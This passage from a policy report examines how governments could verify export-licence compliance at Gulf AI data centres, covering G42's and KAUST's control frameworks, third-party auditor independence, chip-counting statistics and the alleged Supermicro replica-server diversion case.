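G42 has filled part of that gap with its own framework, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). When it received its licences in November 2025, G42 (2025) announced that the RTE would govern the use of the chips. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* lists the RTE's controls. The table gives the usual purpose of each kind of control and the closest requirement in BIS's January 2025 standard.

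| RTE control | Usual purpose | Closest BIS requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Keep unapproved people away from the servers | Guards or alarms, and no windows |
| Logical access | Limit which accounts can reach the machines | FedRAMP High |
| Staff screening | Keep out people with dangerous ties | Exclusions based on past employers |
| Authorisation | Make someone approve access before anyone uses it | FedRAMP High |
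| Monitoring and logging | Record activity and raise alarms | Usage logs and five years of records |
| Segregation | Separate licensed machines from other systems | Separate devices for advanced model weights |

The two frameworks have similar requirements, but BIS's are easier to test against. G42's "robust" access control could mean a fingerprint reader at every rack or a single badge check at the front door. G42 also aligns its controls with the "principles" of NIST 800-53, while BIS required certified compliance with specific controls from that standard. An assessor would need G42's internal documents to know which controls the company had chosen and what counted as a failure.

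G42 has announced a further framework to verify where its chips are, show how they are being used and give regulators a regular channel to the company. It also intends to track the use of its clusters with cryptography, which could make records harder to forge. G42 describes these features as goals, so an assessor should credit them only after seeing them work, separately from the existing access controls and logs.

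#### Does BIS treat it as a model?

G42 said in its November 2025 announcement that the RTE was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. On its website, G42 calls the framework a product of close coordination with the American and Emirati governments. Alvarez & Marsal goes further, calling it "US government-validated".

BIS does not appear to have published an assessment of the RTE or told other operators to copy it. The strongest public praise from an American official came from Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, which BIS is not part of. He said G42's planned monitoring could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

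BIS came closest to an endorsement in July 2026, when it put G42 and Core42 on its list of approved recipients. G42 links that decision partly to the Emirati work on compliance frameworks, which is plausible because officials would have looked at the company's controls before licensing its chips. But approving two companies for a limited period is narrower than approving a set of controls for others to use.

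The Alvarez & Marsal team discloses that, while at another firm, they helped design and implement the RTE. This gives them an interest in describing it as validated, beyond their work at KAUST. Their paper recommends "verification by design", in which operators build checks into a site from the start so that the system produces evidence of its own compliance as it runs. They say the checks at KAUST came directly from the conditions in the export licence.

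This is a sensible way to build a site, because a log that begins on the first day is more useful than one that an operator assembles before an inspection. But the paper's evidence for success is mostly about performance. It cites the ranking of KAUST's supercomputer as the 22nd fastest in the world and the AI models that G42 has produced. These results suggest that the controls did not severely limit performance, but a site without controls could have achieved the same results.

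Alvarez & Marsal also acknowledge that the two projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state, years of planning and individually negotiated licences. An ordinary operator would need a simpler standard it could apply without a team of consultants.

### Turning a requirement into evidence

A requirement is useful to an auditor only if a data centre can fail it. For example, any of these frameworks would include some form of "no unauthorised remote access", but an auditor can't test that until the operator defines "authorised". The operator might decide that only people with a personal account may use the licensed chips, and that it will open an account only after checking the customer. An auditor could test that rule as follows.

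The operator must send every outside connection through one gateway and block all other routes to the chips. Each user must log in with a personal account and a physical security key. When a contract ends, the operator must close the customer's accounts the same day.

To test access controls, the assessor compares the full list of active accounts with the list of approved users. A computer can do this for every account. The assessor then tries to log in with a closed account and to reach the machines without passing through the gateway. Both attempts should fail and appear in the logs.

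Someone also has to read the approval files to see whether the operator checked its customers properly. That takes time, so assessors usually read a sample, and a small sample can miss a lot. Suppose a site has 2,000 accounts, of which 20 have a defective approval, and the assessor reads 60 files at random. Each bad file has a 97% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of missing all 20 is approximately:

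0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The assessor would probably find nothing wrong, and would have to check about 280 files to reduce that risk to 5%. A government can therefore learn very little from an audit report that gives the result without the sample size.

The assessor keeps the account comparison, the sampled files and the results of the attempted break-ins. The operator keeps the gateway's logs, which show the account, time, network address and machines involved in each session. Under the January 2025 standard, the operator had to keep its records for five years and give them to BIS on request.

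The logs and the assessor's tests can miss misuse. An approved customer may lend its account to a barred company or sell computing time to one. A user in China can connect through a server in another country, so the address in the log may be misleading. An administrator with enough access could create a hidden route or delete entries. The logs show who connected but not what they computed, and the assessor's tests cover only the days of testing.

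Comparing the session logs with readings of chip activity can narrow some of these gaps. If 1,000 chips are busy for 80% of a 720-hour month, they have performed 576,000 chip-hours of work. If the logged sessions account for only 500,000, the operator has to explain the other 76,000. The cause might be maintenance, faulty records or a hidden user. The comparison works only if the activity readings come from a system that the suspected administrator cannot alter. It would also miss an approved customer who passes access to someone else, because that customer's sessions appear in the logs like any others.

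In this example, whether access is a violation depends mostly on how BIS defines prohibited access. BIS could forbid all access by Chinese companies, or allow it up to a certain amount of computing power, as it does in the November 2026 rule. The same log entry would be a violation under a full ban but might be lawful under a limit. An assessor can't tell whether the logged traffic is lawful without knowing which rule applies.

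### How strong an attacker must the site withstand?

A site can pass all these tests and still be breached by a skilled enough attacker, so its controls have to match the attacker's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attack that a system could probably stop. The sizes below are rough upper limits.

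| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
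| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

The scale covers the theft of model weights, so a government cannot use it to find out whether a barred company is renting the chips. It matters most at sites that hold valuable weights. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model that its developer has already published, but a site that hosts an American company's newest model might attract attackers with the budgets in the bottom rows.

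The CSIS paper gives a rare outside view of security at a G42 site. In late 2024 its four authors visited the UAE with a group of American technology and security scholars, on a trip the Emirati embassy helped arrange, and toured a data centre used by G42 and Microsoft. Representatives of the two companies told them that the site's security controls matched typical US commercial standards. CSIS found no evidence against this, but questioned whether such controls would be enough as AI improved and attacks by states evolved.

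The tour offers limited support for the companies' claim. Visitors can see guards and locked doors, but not whether the operator closes old accounts or whether anyone reads the alarms. The evidence on Chinese equipment is somewhat better. G42 said it had scrapped hardware worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, some of it from Huawei, though a representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. However, Microsoft was an investor in G42, and an assessor would still need to check the remaining equipment against an inventory.

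Even if the companies' claim is accurate, the site may not be secure against a state attack. Businesses usually design their security against criminals, dishonest employees and opportunistic hackers, who fall under levels 2 and 3 of RAND's scale. A site at level 3 could stop a $1 million operation but fail against a state agency with $10 million and a hundred experts. "Typical US commercial standards" does not match an exact RAND level, so placing the site on the scale would require a detailed assessment. However, ordinary commercial controls are unlikely to reach level 4.

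The January 2025 standard required more than this. To defend against a capable attacker, it limited how fast data could leave and required separate devices for model weights and screening for ties to foreign governments. Meeting it still would not have guaranteed level 4. FedRAMP High lists the controls an assessor checks, while RAND's levels concern whether an attack would succeed, and a site can have every required control and still have an unknown flaw. Testing for level 4 would mean hiring a team with skills close to those of a state agency and letting it attack the site for months.

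### Are American sites any safer?

Emirati officials could fairly reply that the United States does not hold its own data centres to the same security requirements. An American company does not need an export licence to install the same chips in Virginia, so BIS cannot use licence conditions to require windowless halls or yearly assessments there. The doubts in the CSIS paper apply explicitly to commercial controls in both countries.

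The reply is persuasive when the threat is remote hacking. A Chinese intelligence agency can attack a data centre in Virginia over the internet as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. If both run the same model, the agency needs to break into only one, so strict security at the Gulf site might lead it to attack the one in Virginia instead.

Other risks depend on location. American authorities can search a site in Virginia with a court's permission and arrest an employee who steals from it, while in Abu Dhabi they need the host government's help. The host government might also be the attacker, in which case guards and staff screening offer little protection, because that government licenses the guards. CSIS says that DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm, took part in hacking and mass surveillance, and that much of it reportedly became part of G42 after a scandal in 2019.

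Governments could address the complaint about fairness by basing the required security level on what a site holds. A model valuable enough to need level 4 in Abu Dhabi also needs it in Virginia. The foreign site would have additional requirements only for risks specific to its location, such as seizure of the chips or secret access by the host government. To make this work, the US government would have to regulate its own companies' data centres, which BIS cannot do by attaching conditions to exports.

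## Third-party validators: appointment, work and independence

A government that sets security requirements for a foreign data centre can leave the testing to a private firm. The value of that firm's findings depends on who chose it, who pays it, what it may examine and who receives its report.

Under the January 2025 standard, an operator would have chosen its own assessor from firms that FedRAMP had accredited. The Commerce Department took closer control at KAUST by approving Alvarez & Marsal as third-party security consultant for one group of chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions for G42 and Humain only in general terms, so KAUST is the clearest public example of the role.

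### The consultant at KAUST

KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer has an older part that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and a newer GPU partition with 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 with a CPU. KAUST took ownership of the GPUs from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025. KAUST's announcement, *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*, says it did so "in full compliance" with BIS's licence conditions but does not mention the consultant.

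Neither the licence conditions nor the consultant's contract appears to be public. The word "approved" suggests that KAUST proposed the firm and the Commerce Department could have refused it. KAUST probably pays the consultant, since Alvarez & Marsal counts the outside verifier among an operator's largest compliance costs. It is unclear whether the consultant reports to BIS directly or through KAUST, and whether KAUST can comment on findings before BIS receives them.

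Alvarez & Marsal's *American AI Exports Program* (2026) summarises the firm's comments to the Commerce Department. The firm recommended that an independent American consultant validate each site's controls, monitor them continuously and be obliged to escalate violations. Without the duty to escalate, a consultant could let the operator fix a breach quietly. These are proposals from a firm that sells the service, but its duties at KAUST are probably similar.

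### How KAUST reviews research projects

Alvarez & Marsal reports that KAUST based its screening on a committee that had evaluated computing projects since 2009, and that the university added the checks on end use, data and AI models that the licence required. The committee is apparently the Research Computing Allocation Committee, which shares out time on KAUST's machines.

KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) shows how the process worked before the GPU partition arrived. It covers the CPU partition and a smaller cluster called Ibex, which were also subject to US export rules. For a production project on the CPU partition involving an outside organisation, the steps were roughly these:

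1. The organisation applies, and a representative with authority to bind it signs.
2. Each user applies separately. KAUST checks the users and the organisation against the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties.
3. The lead researcher submits a proposal. KAUST's computing staff check that the software is ready, and reviewers assess the science.
4. The committee, which KAUST (2025) describes as reviewing proposals monthly, makes the final decision.
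5. The researcher reports at least every three months on everything the project has done on the machine.

In a proposal form, KAUST (2025) asks about outside contracts that restrict publication or access by nationality, and about documents marked as export-controlled. It bans military, intelligence and weapons work, and limits the CPU partition to listed fields such as desalination, clean combustion and climate science.

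A scientific committee has expertise that a compliance department usually lacks. For example, a combustion specialist can tell whether a combustion project really needs the software and computing time it requests. But the committee's members may be colleagues of the applicants, and KAUST wants researchers to use its expensive machine. The committee also approves a plan that the user may not follow, and the user writes the progress reports. An outside consultant is most useful for addressing these weaknesses.

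KAUST needed different rules for the new chips. In 2024 it allowed applications from organisations and nationals of a group of countries that included China and Russia, subject to screening and the licence conditions. The GPU rules restrict even approved users who travel to a country under a US arms embargo, according to KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*. Users off campus must connect through a private network, log in to a virtual desktop with a password and a second factor, and then go through another machine to reach the GPUs.

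Users submit their work to a scheduler, a program that decides which chips run which job. Its records give the consultant a way to compare approved projects with actual use. KAUST also makes users justify requests for more than 64 GPUs. To see what difference this makes, take the 2,788,000 GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model on a restricted version of the H100. At a similar speed per chip:

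2,788,000 ÷ 2,800 ≈ 996 hours, or about 41 days, on the whole machine

2,788,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 43,600 hours, or about five years, within one user's normal limit

Someone secretly training a model of that size would have to obtain a large allocation or spread the work over many accounts. Either should stand out in the scheduler's records, though smaller misuse would be much harder to detect.

Alvarez & Marsal may also miss GPUs elsewhere on the campus, because it describes its appointment as covering only the GPU partition. KAUST staff can buy GPUs for other clusters and for desktop workstations after the review set out in KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*. In June 2026 the university also had a separate cloud GPU service, whose users had to accept that KAUST would log and monitor everything they did (KAUST, 2026).

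There is little public evidence of how well KAUST's controls work. KAUST's documents confirm only that many of them exist. Alvarez & Marsal calls the arrangement possibly the most demanding compliance framework for any AI deployment, but does not say how many projects the committee refused, how many alerts the monitoring raised or how many violations were escalated.

### What other assessors sign

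Businesses already rely on outside assessors to judge data centres, usually through one of three established models. The first, SOC 2, is a reporting framework from the professional body for American accountants. The second, ISO 27001, is an international standard for managing information security. The third is FedRAMP, which BIS used in its 2025 standard.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
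|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Licensed accounting firm | Certification body, normally accredited | Accredited assessment organisation |
| What the assessor tests | Controls that the operator describes, against common criteria | The operator's system for finding and managing security risks | Controls that the government selects |
| Time covered | Usually three to twelve months | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits | Initial assessment, yearly reassessment and monthly monitoring data |
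| What the assessor signs | An opinion, with the tests and exceptions listed | A certificate of conformity | A report of findings and remaining risks |
| Who decides whether to trust the site | The reader of the report | The certification body, then the customer | A US government agency |

In a SOC 2 examination, the operator describes its system and claims that its controls meet the criteria, and an accountant gives an opinion on that claim. Even a favourable report can list controls that failed on particular occasions, so a reader has to check the test results as well as the opinion. The operator also decides what the description covers, and could leave out a building or a group of servers.

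ISO 27001 gives the operator more freedom to choose its controls. The operator assesses its own risks, decides how to treat them and explains why it has left out any control on a standard list. The auditor checks that the operator runs this process properly. Two certified data centres can therefore have quite different locks, logs and staff checks.

FedRAMP is the closest fit for a licensed foreign site because a government sets the controls, an outside firm tests them, and an official accepts or rejects the remaining risk. An assessor can report a serious weakness without deciding what the government should do about it. But FedRAMP's purpose is to protect federal data, so an assessor can confirm that a customer logged in securely without checking whether a barred Chinese company owns that customer.

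None of the three was designed to show that licensed chips are still in their racks or that their users obey an export licence. BIS could accept an existing report as evidence of basic security and have its own consultant test only the licence conditions, so that the operator would not pay twice for the same checks. The consultant would still need to check that the report covers the same building, machines and dates.

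### Testing a control once, over time and continuously

An assessor can test whether a control is well designed, whether it worked throughout a period, or whether it is working now. For example, an assessor could apply each test to KAUST's rule of disabling any account on the CPU partition that goes unused for more than 60 days.

An assessor tests a control's design by reading the rule, looking at the setting that enforces it and perhaps watching the system disable one account. This shows that the control can work. A SOC 2 Type I report covers design on a single date. It is a reasonable first check on a new site, which has no history to examine.

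To test whether a control worked throughout a period, the assessor needs records. For a period from January to June, she lists every account that was inactive for more than 60 days, checks when the system disabled each one and looks for exceptions. A SOC 2 Type II report contains this kind of evidence, which reveals failures that a single test would miss, such as a setting that an administrator turned off for three weeks in March.

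Operating evidence still covers only past performance. If the control fails on 1 July and the assessor returns only after December, an unused account could stay open for six months before anyone outside the company notices. With continuous monitoring, software compares login records with active accounts every night and sends an alert about any mismatch, so the failure lasts about a day if someone reads the alert.

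Monitoring also adds little unless it is independent. If the operator's own staff run the software and forward only the alerts they consider serious, the operator is still reporting on itself. A consultant should receive the raw feed, know when it stops and be able to check that the sensors and logs are complete. Software can only raise alerts about conditions its programmers anticipated, so a person still has to visit the site, interview the staff and look for new ways around the controls.

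### How much confidence an audit can give

Researchers have begun to define how much an outsider may conclude about an AI company from a given amount of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The paper covers developers of the most advanced models, not foreign data centres, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems.

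| Level | Typical engagement | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several weeks, with access to one system and a few internal documents | The system's claims survive basic tests |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records, interviews and some monitoring | The company's practices broadly match its claims |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors are unlikely, and deception is harder |
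| 4, very high | Continuous verification of systems, hardware and management | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They warn that auditors at these levels are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

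This is a problem for export control because diversion is usually deliberate. But data centres are easier to audit than AI companies in one respect, because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. A consultant might be highly confident about the hardware but reach only level 1 or 2 on how customers use it. BIS would learn more if the consultant gave a separate level for each question instead of one for the whole site.

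Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor judges one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-controlled system and miss a riskier one. This could happen at KAUST if an auditor treated the GPU partition as representative of every GPU on campus. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when any of those assumptions stops being true. At a data centre, a new customer, a new owner or a change to the network could invalidate the relevant finding.

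### What happened when polluters chose their auditors

Even a skilled auditor with full access may have a reason to overlook problems. The operator usually pays the auditor, can hire a different one next year and could lose its chips if the report is bad. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a randomised trial at factories in Gujarat, India.

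Plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat had to hire a certified private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
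- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

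Across all the pollutants in the comparison, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

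The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together in the trial, so they could not say how much each contributed. A government that adopts only the cheapest of these measures may not get the full 80% reduction.

#### What carries over to data centres

In both cases, the company being examined pays for a report that a regulator will use against it if the findings are bad, so the conflict of interest is nearly the same. Gujarat had also certified its auditors, which suggests that a list of qualified firms is not enough to ensure honest reports.

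The work itself is less similar. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A consultant can recount chips or test a closed account again almost as easily, so back-checks should work well for hardware and access controls. But a second team checking last month's remote session could only reread the logs, and any gap or forgery in them would affect its check too. Judgements about whether a customer's stated purpose is plausible would be even harder to check, because two honest experts might disagree.

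The market also differs, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to reassign among them, while the Gulf has only a few licensed sites. A large consulting firm has a global reputation to protect and depends on the Commerce Department for approval, which may make it more careful than a small local auditor. But its contract may be worth far more, which would make losing it worse. The trial is strong evidence that the risk is real, but not a good estimate of how often a consultant at a data centre would lie.

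### Advisers who check their own work

A consultant can also lose its independence by designing an operator's access controls before auditing them. A bad finding would then embarrass the consultant as well as its client. Even if everyone is honest, the assessors may share the designers' blind spots.

Established models of auditing and certification restrict assessors from reviewing their own work. Accountants' independence rules limit what an auditor may design or manage for a client, ISO 27001 certification bodies may not offer consulting on the management systems they certify, and a FedRAMP assessor may not assess a system it helped to prepare. BIS does not appear to have published an equivalent rule for third-party security consultants.

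Alvarez & Marsal's list of services includes designing a data centre's controls, helping the operator deal with BIS and serving as third-party security consultant. The list does not show that the firm has verified its own designs at KAUST. Its team worked on G42's controls earlier, at another firm, and there is no public sign that the team now audits them. But Alvarez & Marsal wants the outside verifier involved "from design through operations", which would make it difficult to separate design from verification.

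There is a good argument for involving the verifier early. A verifier who sees the plans can warn the operator that a log will be useless before the operator has spent millions on it. Early advice can also help an operator with a deadline, such as KAUST, which had to satisfy BIS while keeping to its research timetable. The verifier could explain what evidence it will need and reject a design that cannot supply it, without designing the replacement, much as building inspectors do. If the operator needs more help, a different firm should provide it.

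### Remedies and their costs

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy. A public or professional body would test firms for competence, require them to disclose their financial ties and remove those that do poor work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, with government approval of its standards and power to revoke accreditation. Such a body needs money, staff and time to develop its tests. If its requirements are too strict, it will protect the first few accredited firms from competition. Gujarat also shows the danger of relying on accreditation alone.

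Random assignment would limit the operator's power to choose more directly. BIS, or the accrediting body, could draw a name from the firms that have no conflict at that site. However, the pool may be small. If five firms are qualified and the operator has used two as advisers, only three can enter the draw. Changing validators often would also waste what each firm had learned about a complicated site and spread knowledge of its defences more widely. Assignments of perhaps three years would be a sensible compromise.

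Operators could pay their fees into a common pool, from which an independent body would pay the consultants. The operator would still pay but could no longer withhold payment over a bad report. The fee would have to rise with the size and complexity of the site. A single fixed fee, as in Gujarat, would not suit both KAUST, with 2,800 chips, and Humain, with approval for up to 35,000 more powerful ones. If the independent body set the fee too low, consultants would save money by testing less.

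In a back-check, a second team would repeat some of the first team's tests without telling the consultant in advance which ones. BIS could start with chip counts, active accounts and attempts to bypass the login system, because errors there are easy to spot. The host government would have to admit the second team, and the operator would have to expose sensitive systems to more people. Government officers could repeat some of the tests during their own visits.

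Liability gives a consultant something to lose, but it depends on the chance of being caught. Consider a firm that earns $3 million a year from an operator and expects to lose a year's fees if it reports a breach. If there is a 25% chance that back-checks will expose a false report, the penalty must exceed:

$3 million ÷ 0.25 = $12 million

If the chance of catching a false report is only 5%, the penalty must exceed $60 million. Back-checks raise that chance, so a government can deter false reports with smaller penalties. Very large penalties also cause problems, because firms will pay more for insurance, avoid difficult sites or fill their reports with so many caveats that BIS can't use them. A fair rule would punish a consultant who hides a breach or skips a promised test, but not one deceived by a competent state intelligence agency.

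BIS will also have to decide how a consultant's liability relates to that of the chip supplier, the operator and the other companies involved, and how to handle accreditation, conflicts of interest and the concentration of work in a few firms. Alvarez & Marsal leaves these questions open. It says, reasonably, that it should have no privileged voice on them, given its commercial interest.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors. The same rule would make sense for consultants, operators and perhaps BIS officials, since an assessor who hopes to work for G42 next year has a conflict of interest even if her firm has none. But the rule would keep some experienced people out of the work while there are few to replace them.

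If BIS could adopt only two of these remedies, it should probably choose back-checks and a ban on assessors verifying their own designs. Neither needs a large pool of firms, and BIS could write both into the next licence. Random assignment would be more valuable later, once there are enough sites and assessors to draw from.

### The time and cost of qualifying

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large AI programme starting from scratch would need 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified operation at scale. It puts the total expense at a single-digit percentage of the programme's cost of ownership, much of it for the initial design, the outside verifier and the operator's own monitoring and reporting. The firm does not show the data behind these estimates, and it has an interest in making the work look affordable to clients but too difficult to do without expert help.

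The ranges are also wide. A single-digit percentage of a programme that costs $10 billion over its life could be anywhere from $100 million to more than $900 million. The estimate covers the whole system of controls and does not list the outside consultant's fee separately. An operator that already runs a secure commercial data centre would presumably pay less, while one that has to replace its network or rebuild a server hall could pay more.

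The delay from verification may matter more than its cost, because an operator that waited for verification before switching its chips on could lose a large part of their useful life. To avoid this, it would have to build the controls while planning the site and waiting for its licence. BIS could also allow a small part of the cluster to start under close supervision, then release the rest as the operator gathers evidence that its controls work.

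Alvarez & Marsal considers the shortage of qualified people the main constraint, because few understand all of export law, AI security, cloud systems and how to deal with regulators. A team could combine specialists in each, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI audits. Until more such teams exist, strict independence rules will lengthen the wait for an assessor, and operators will have a strong argument for letting the firm that designed their controls also check them.

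## Counting and locating the chips

Counting chips takes less expertise than most of an assessor's work. An inspector starts with a list of the chips that should be at the site and checks whether the hardware in the racks matches it. On later visits, she also looks for signs that any of the hardware has been removed.

### From the delivery record to the rack

The list of chips should come from the exporter, because an operator that has diverted chips can leave them out of its own inventory. A server maker's records normally give each machine's serial number, shipping date and delivery address. The inspector compares these with the host country's customs entries and the operator's inventory. If the maker shipped a server that the operator never recorded, the inspector can ask about it before travelling.

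Serial numbers matter because totals are easy to fake. An operator that is 1,000 chips short could borrow 1,000 from another company for the week of the inspection, and the total would be right. The inspector would notice only if she checked the serial numbers.

A label on the server is the quickest identification to read, but also the easiest to replace. Software on the server can list every GPU inside, which lets the inspector cover the whole site in hours, but the operator controls that software and could alter the list. Newer chips provide the best evidence because they leave the factory with a secret key that is hard to extract. The inspector sends the chip a random number to sign with the key, then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. A replica has no key, so it cannot produce the signature. The random number changes each time, so an earlier signature cannot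 be reused.

After a count, the inspector can put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the racks, as nuclear inspectors do, and check the seals on her next visit instead of recounting every chip. Seals are more practical for spare chips in storage than for a working data centre, where technicians often open servers to replace failed parts and every broken seal needs a logged reason and a recount. Seals also don't make the original count more accurate. If the inspector mistook replicas for real chips, checking the seals later won't reveal the error.

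Some chips are missing because they failed and the operator sent them back for repair. If 1% of a site's chips are away for repair, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them, and the inspector needs the repair records to tell these from stolen chips.

### How many chips to check

Examining 100,000 chips by hand could take weeks, so the inspector takes a random sample. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and she checks *n* of them, the chance that she finds at least one gap is:

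1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is present. Multiplying that chance by itself n times gives the probability that she sees only chips that are present, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that she finds a gap. For a site with 100,000 declared chips:

| Chips missing | Share missing | Chips checked | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
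| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, an inspector needs to check about 3 ÷ f randomly chosen entries on the list to have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If she checks 300 entries out of 100,000 and finds no gap, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 chips are missing, but several hundred still could be.

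The size of a site makes little difference to the chance of detection if the same share of chips is missing. At KAUST, 1% of the 2,800 GPUs would be 28 chips, and a sample of 300 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But a smuggler wants a certain number of chips, which is easier to hide at a larger site because it is a smaller share of the total. The threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is roughly 760 H100s. If that many went missing from a site with 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 90% chance of revealing the loss. At a site with a million, the chance would fall to about 20%, and the inspector would need to check nearly 4,000 chips to reach 95%.

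### When the formula fails

The formula works only if the inspector has a complete list, picks from it at random, makes independent checks and always notices when a chip she looks for is missing.

An inspector can easily make fewer independent checks than she intends, because many AI servers hold eight GPUs. If she opens 38 servers, she can count 304 chips. But if someone has removed whole servers, she has made only 38 independent checks, and her chance of finding a 1% gap is about 32%. To make 300 independent checks, she should visit 300 servers and check one chip in each. Nvidia commonly sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs, so the 35,000 that BIS approved for G42 would fill about 486 racks. An inspector could visit every rack and then open a random selection of the servers inside.

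Advance notice is a bigger problem. An operator that has moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to an unapproved building across town can, with a week's warning, bring them back for the inspection and move them out again the following week. Even a full count would find no gap. The inspector can make this harder by arriving at short notice and drawing the sample only after she is inside. Teams should count all of a company's sites on the same day, so that it cannot move chips between sites to have them counted twice.

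The last condition fails if the operator replaces missing chips with replicas. Let *d* be the chance that a check exposes a replica. The formula becomes:

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are replicas and a check exposes only one replica in ten, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of exposing at least one, the same chance as if 0.1% of the chips were missing. The inspector would need 3,000 of these weak checks to match 300 good ones. If she only reads labels and the replicas have convincing labels, *d* is close to zero, and even checking all 100,000 chips might not expose any replicas.

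### *United States v. Liaw*

American prosecutors say something like this happened in the Supermicro case. In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The details below are allegations, mostly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

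Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of "Company-1", the Southeast Asian pass-through company, to order servers as if the company would use them itself. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

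Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growth in orders. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says they put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

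For Supermicro's audit in August 2025, the defendants and others allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. According to KEYT's account of the indictment, Sun sent pictures of the replicas to one of the auditors, who was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, the company being audited. If this is true, the audit failed before anyone had to recognise a replica, and the auditor had a cruder conflict of interest than the one in Gujarat.

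The Commerce Department carried out its own end-use check in December 2025, visiting to confirm that the servers were at the location listed in the paperwork. Prosecutors say Sun helped prepare some of the same replicas for the visit and, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, made false statements to a department officer. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but that description does not establish whether the officer was deceived.

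The Department of Justice also does not disclose what led it, the FBI and BIS to investigate the scheme. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, but investigators may have obtained the footage only later. The case is therefore weak evidence that inspections catch diversion and better evidence that they can miss it, because the real servers were allegedly gone before both visits.

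Plugging in a few servers at random would have been a much better test than checking boxes and labels, since the replicas did not work. Checking the labels of a larger sample would not have helped much, because an inspector might have gone through the whole warehouse without noticing that any servers were missing, even if all of them were replicas.

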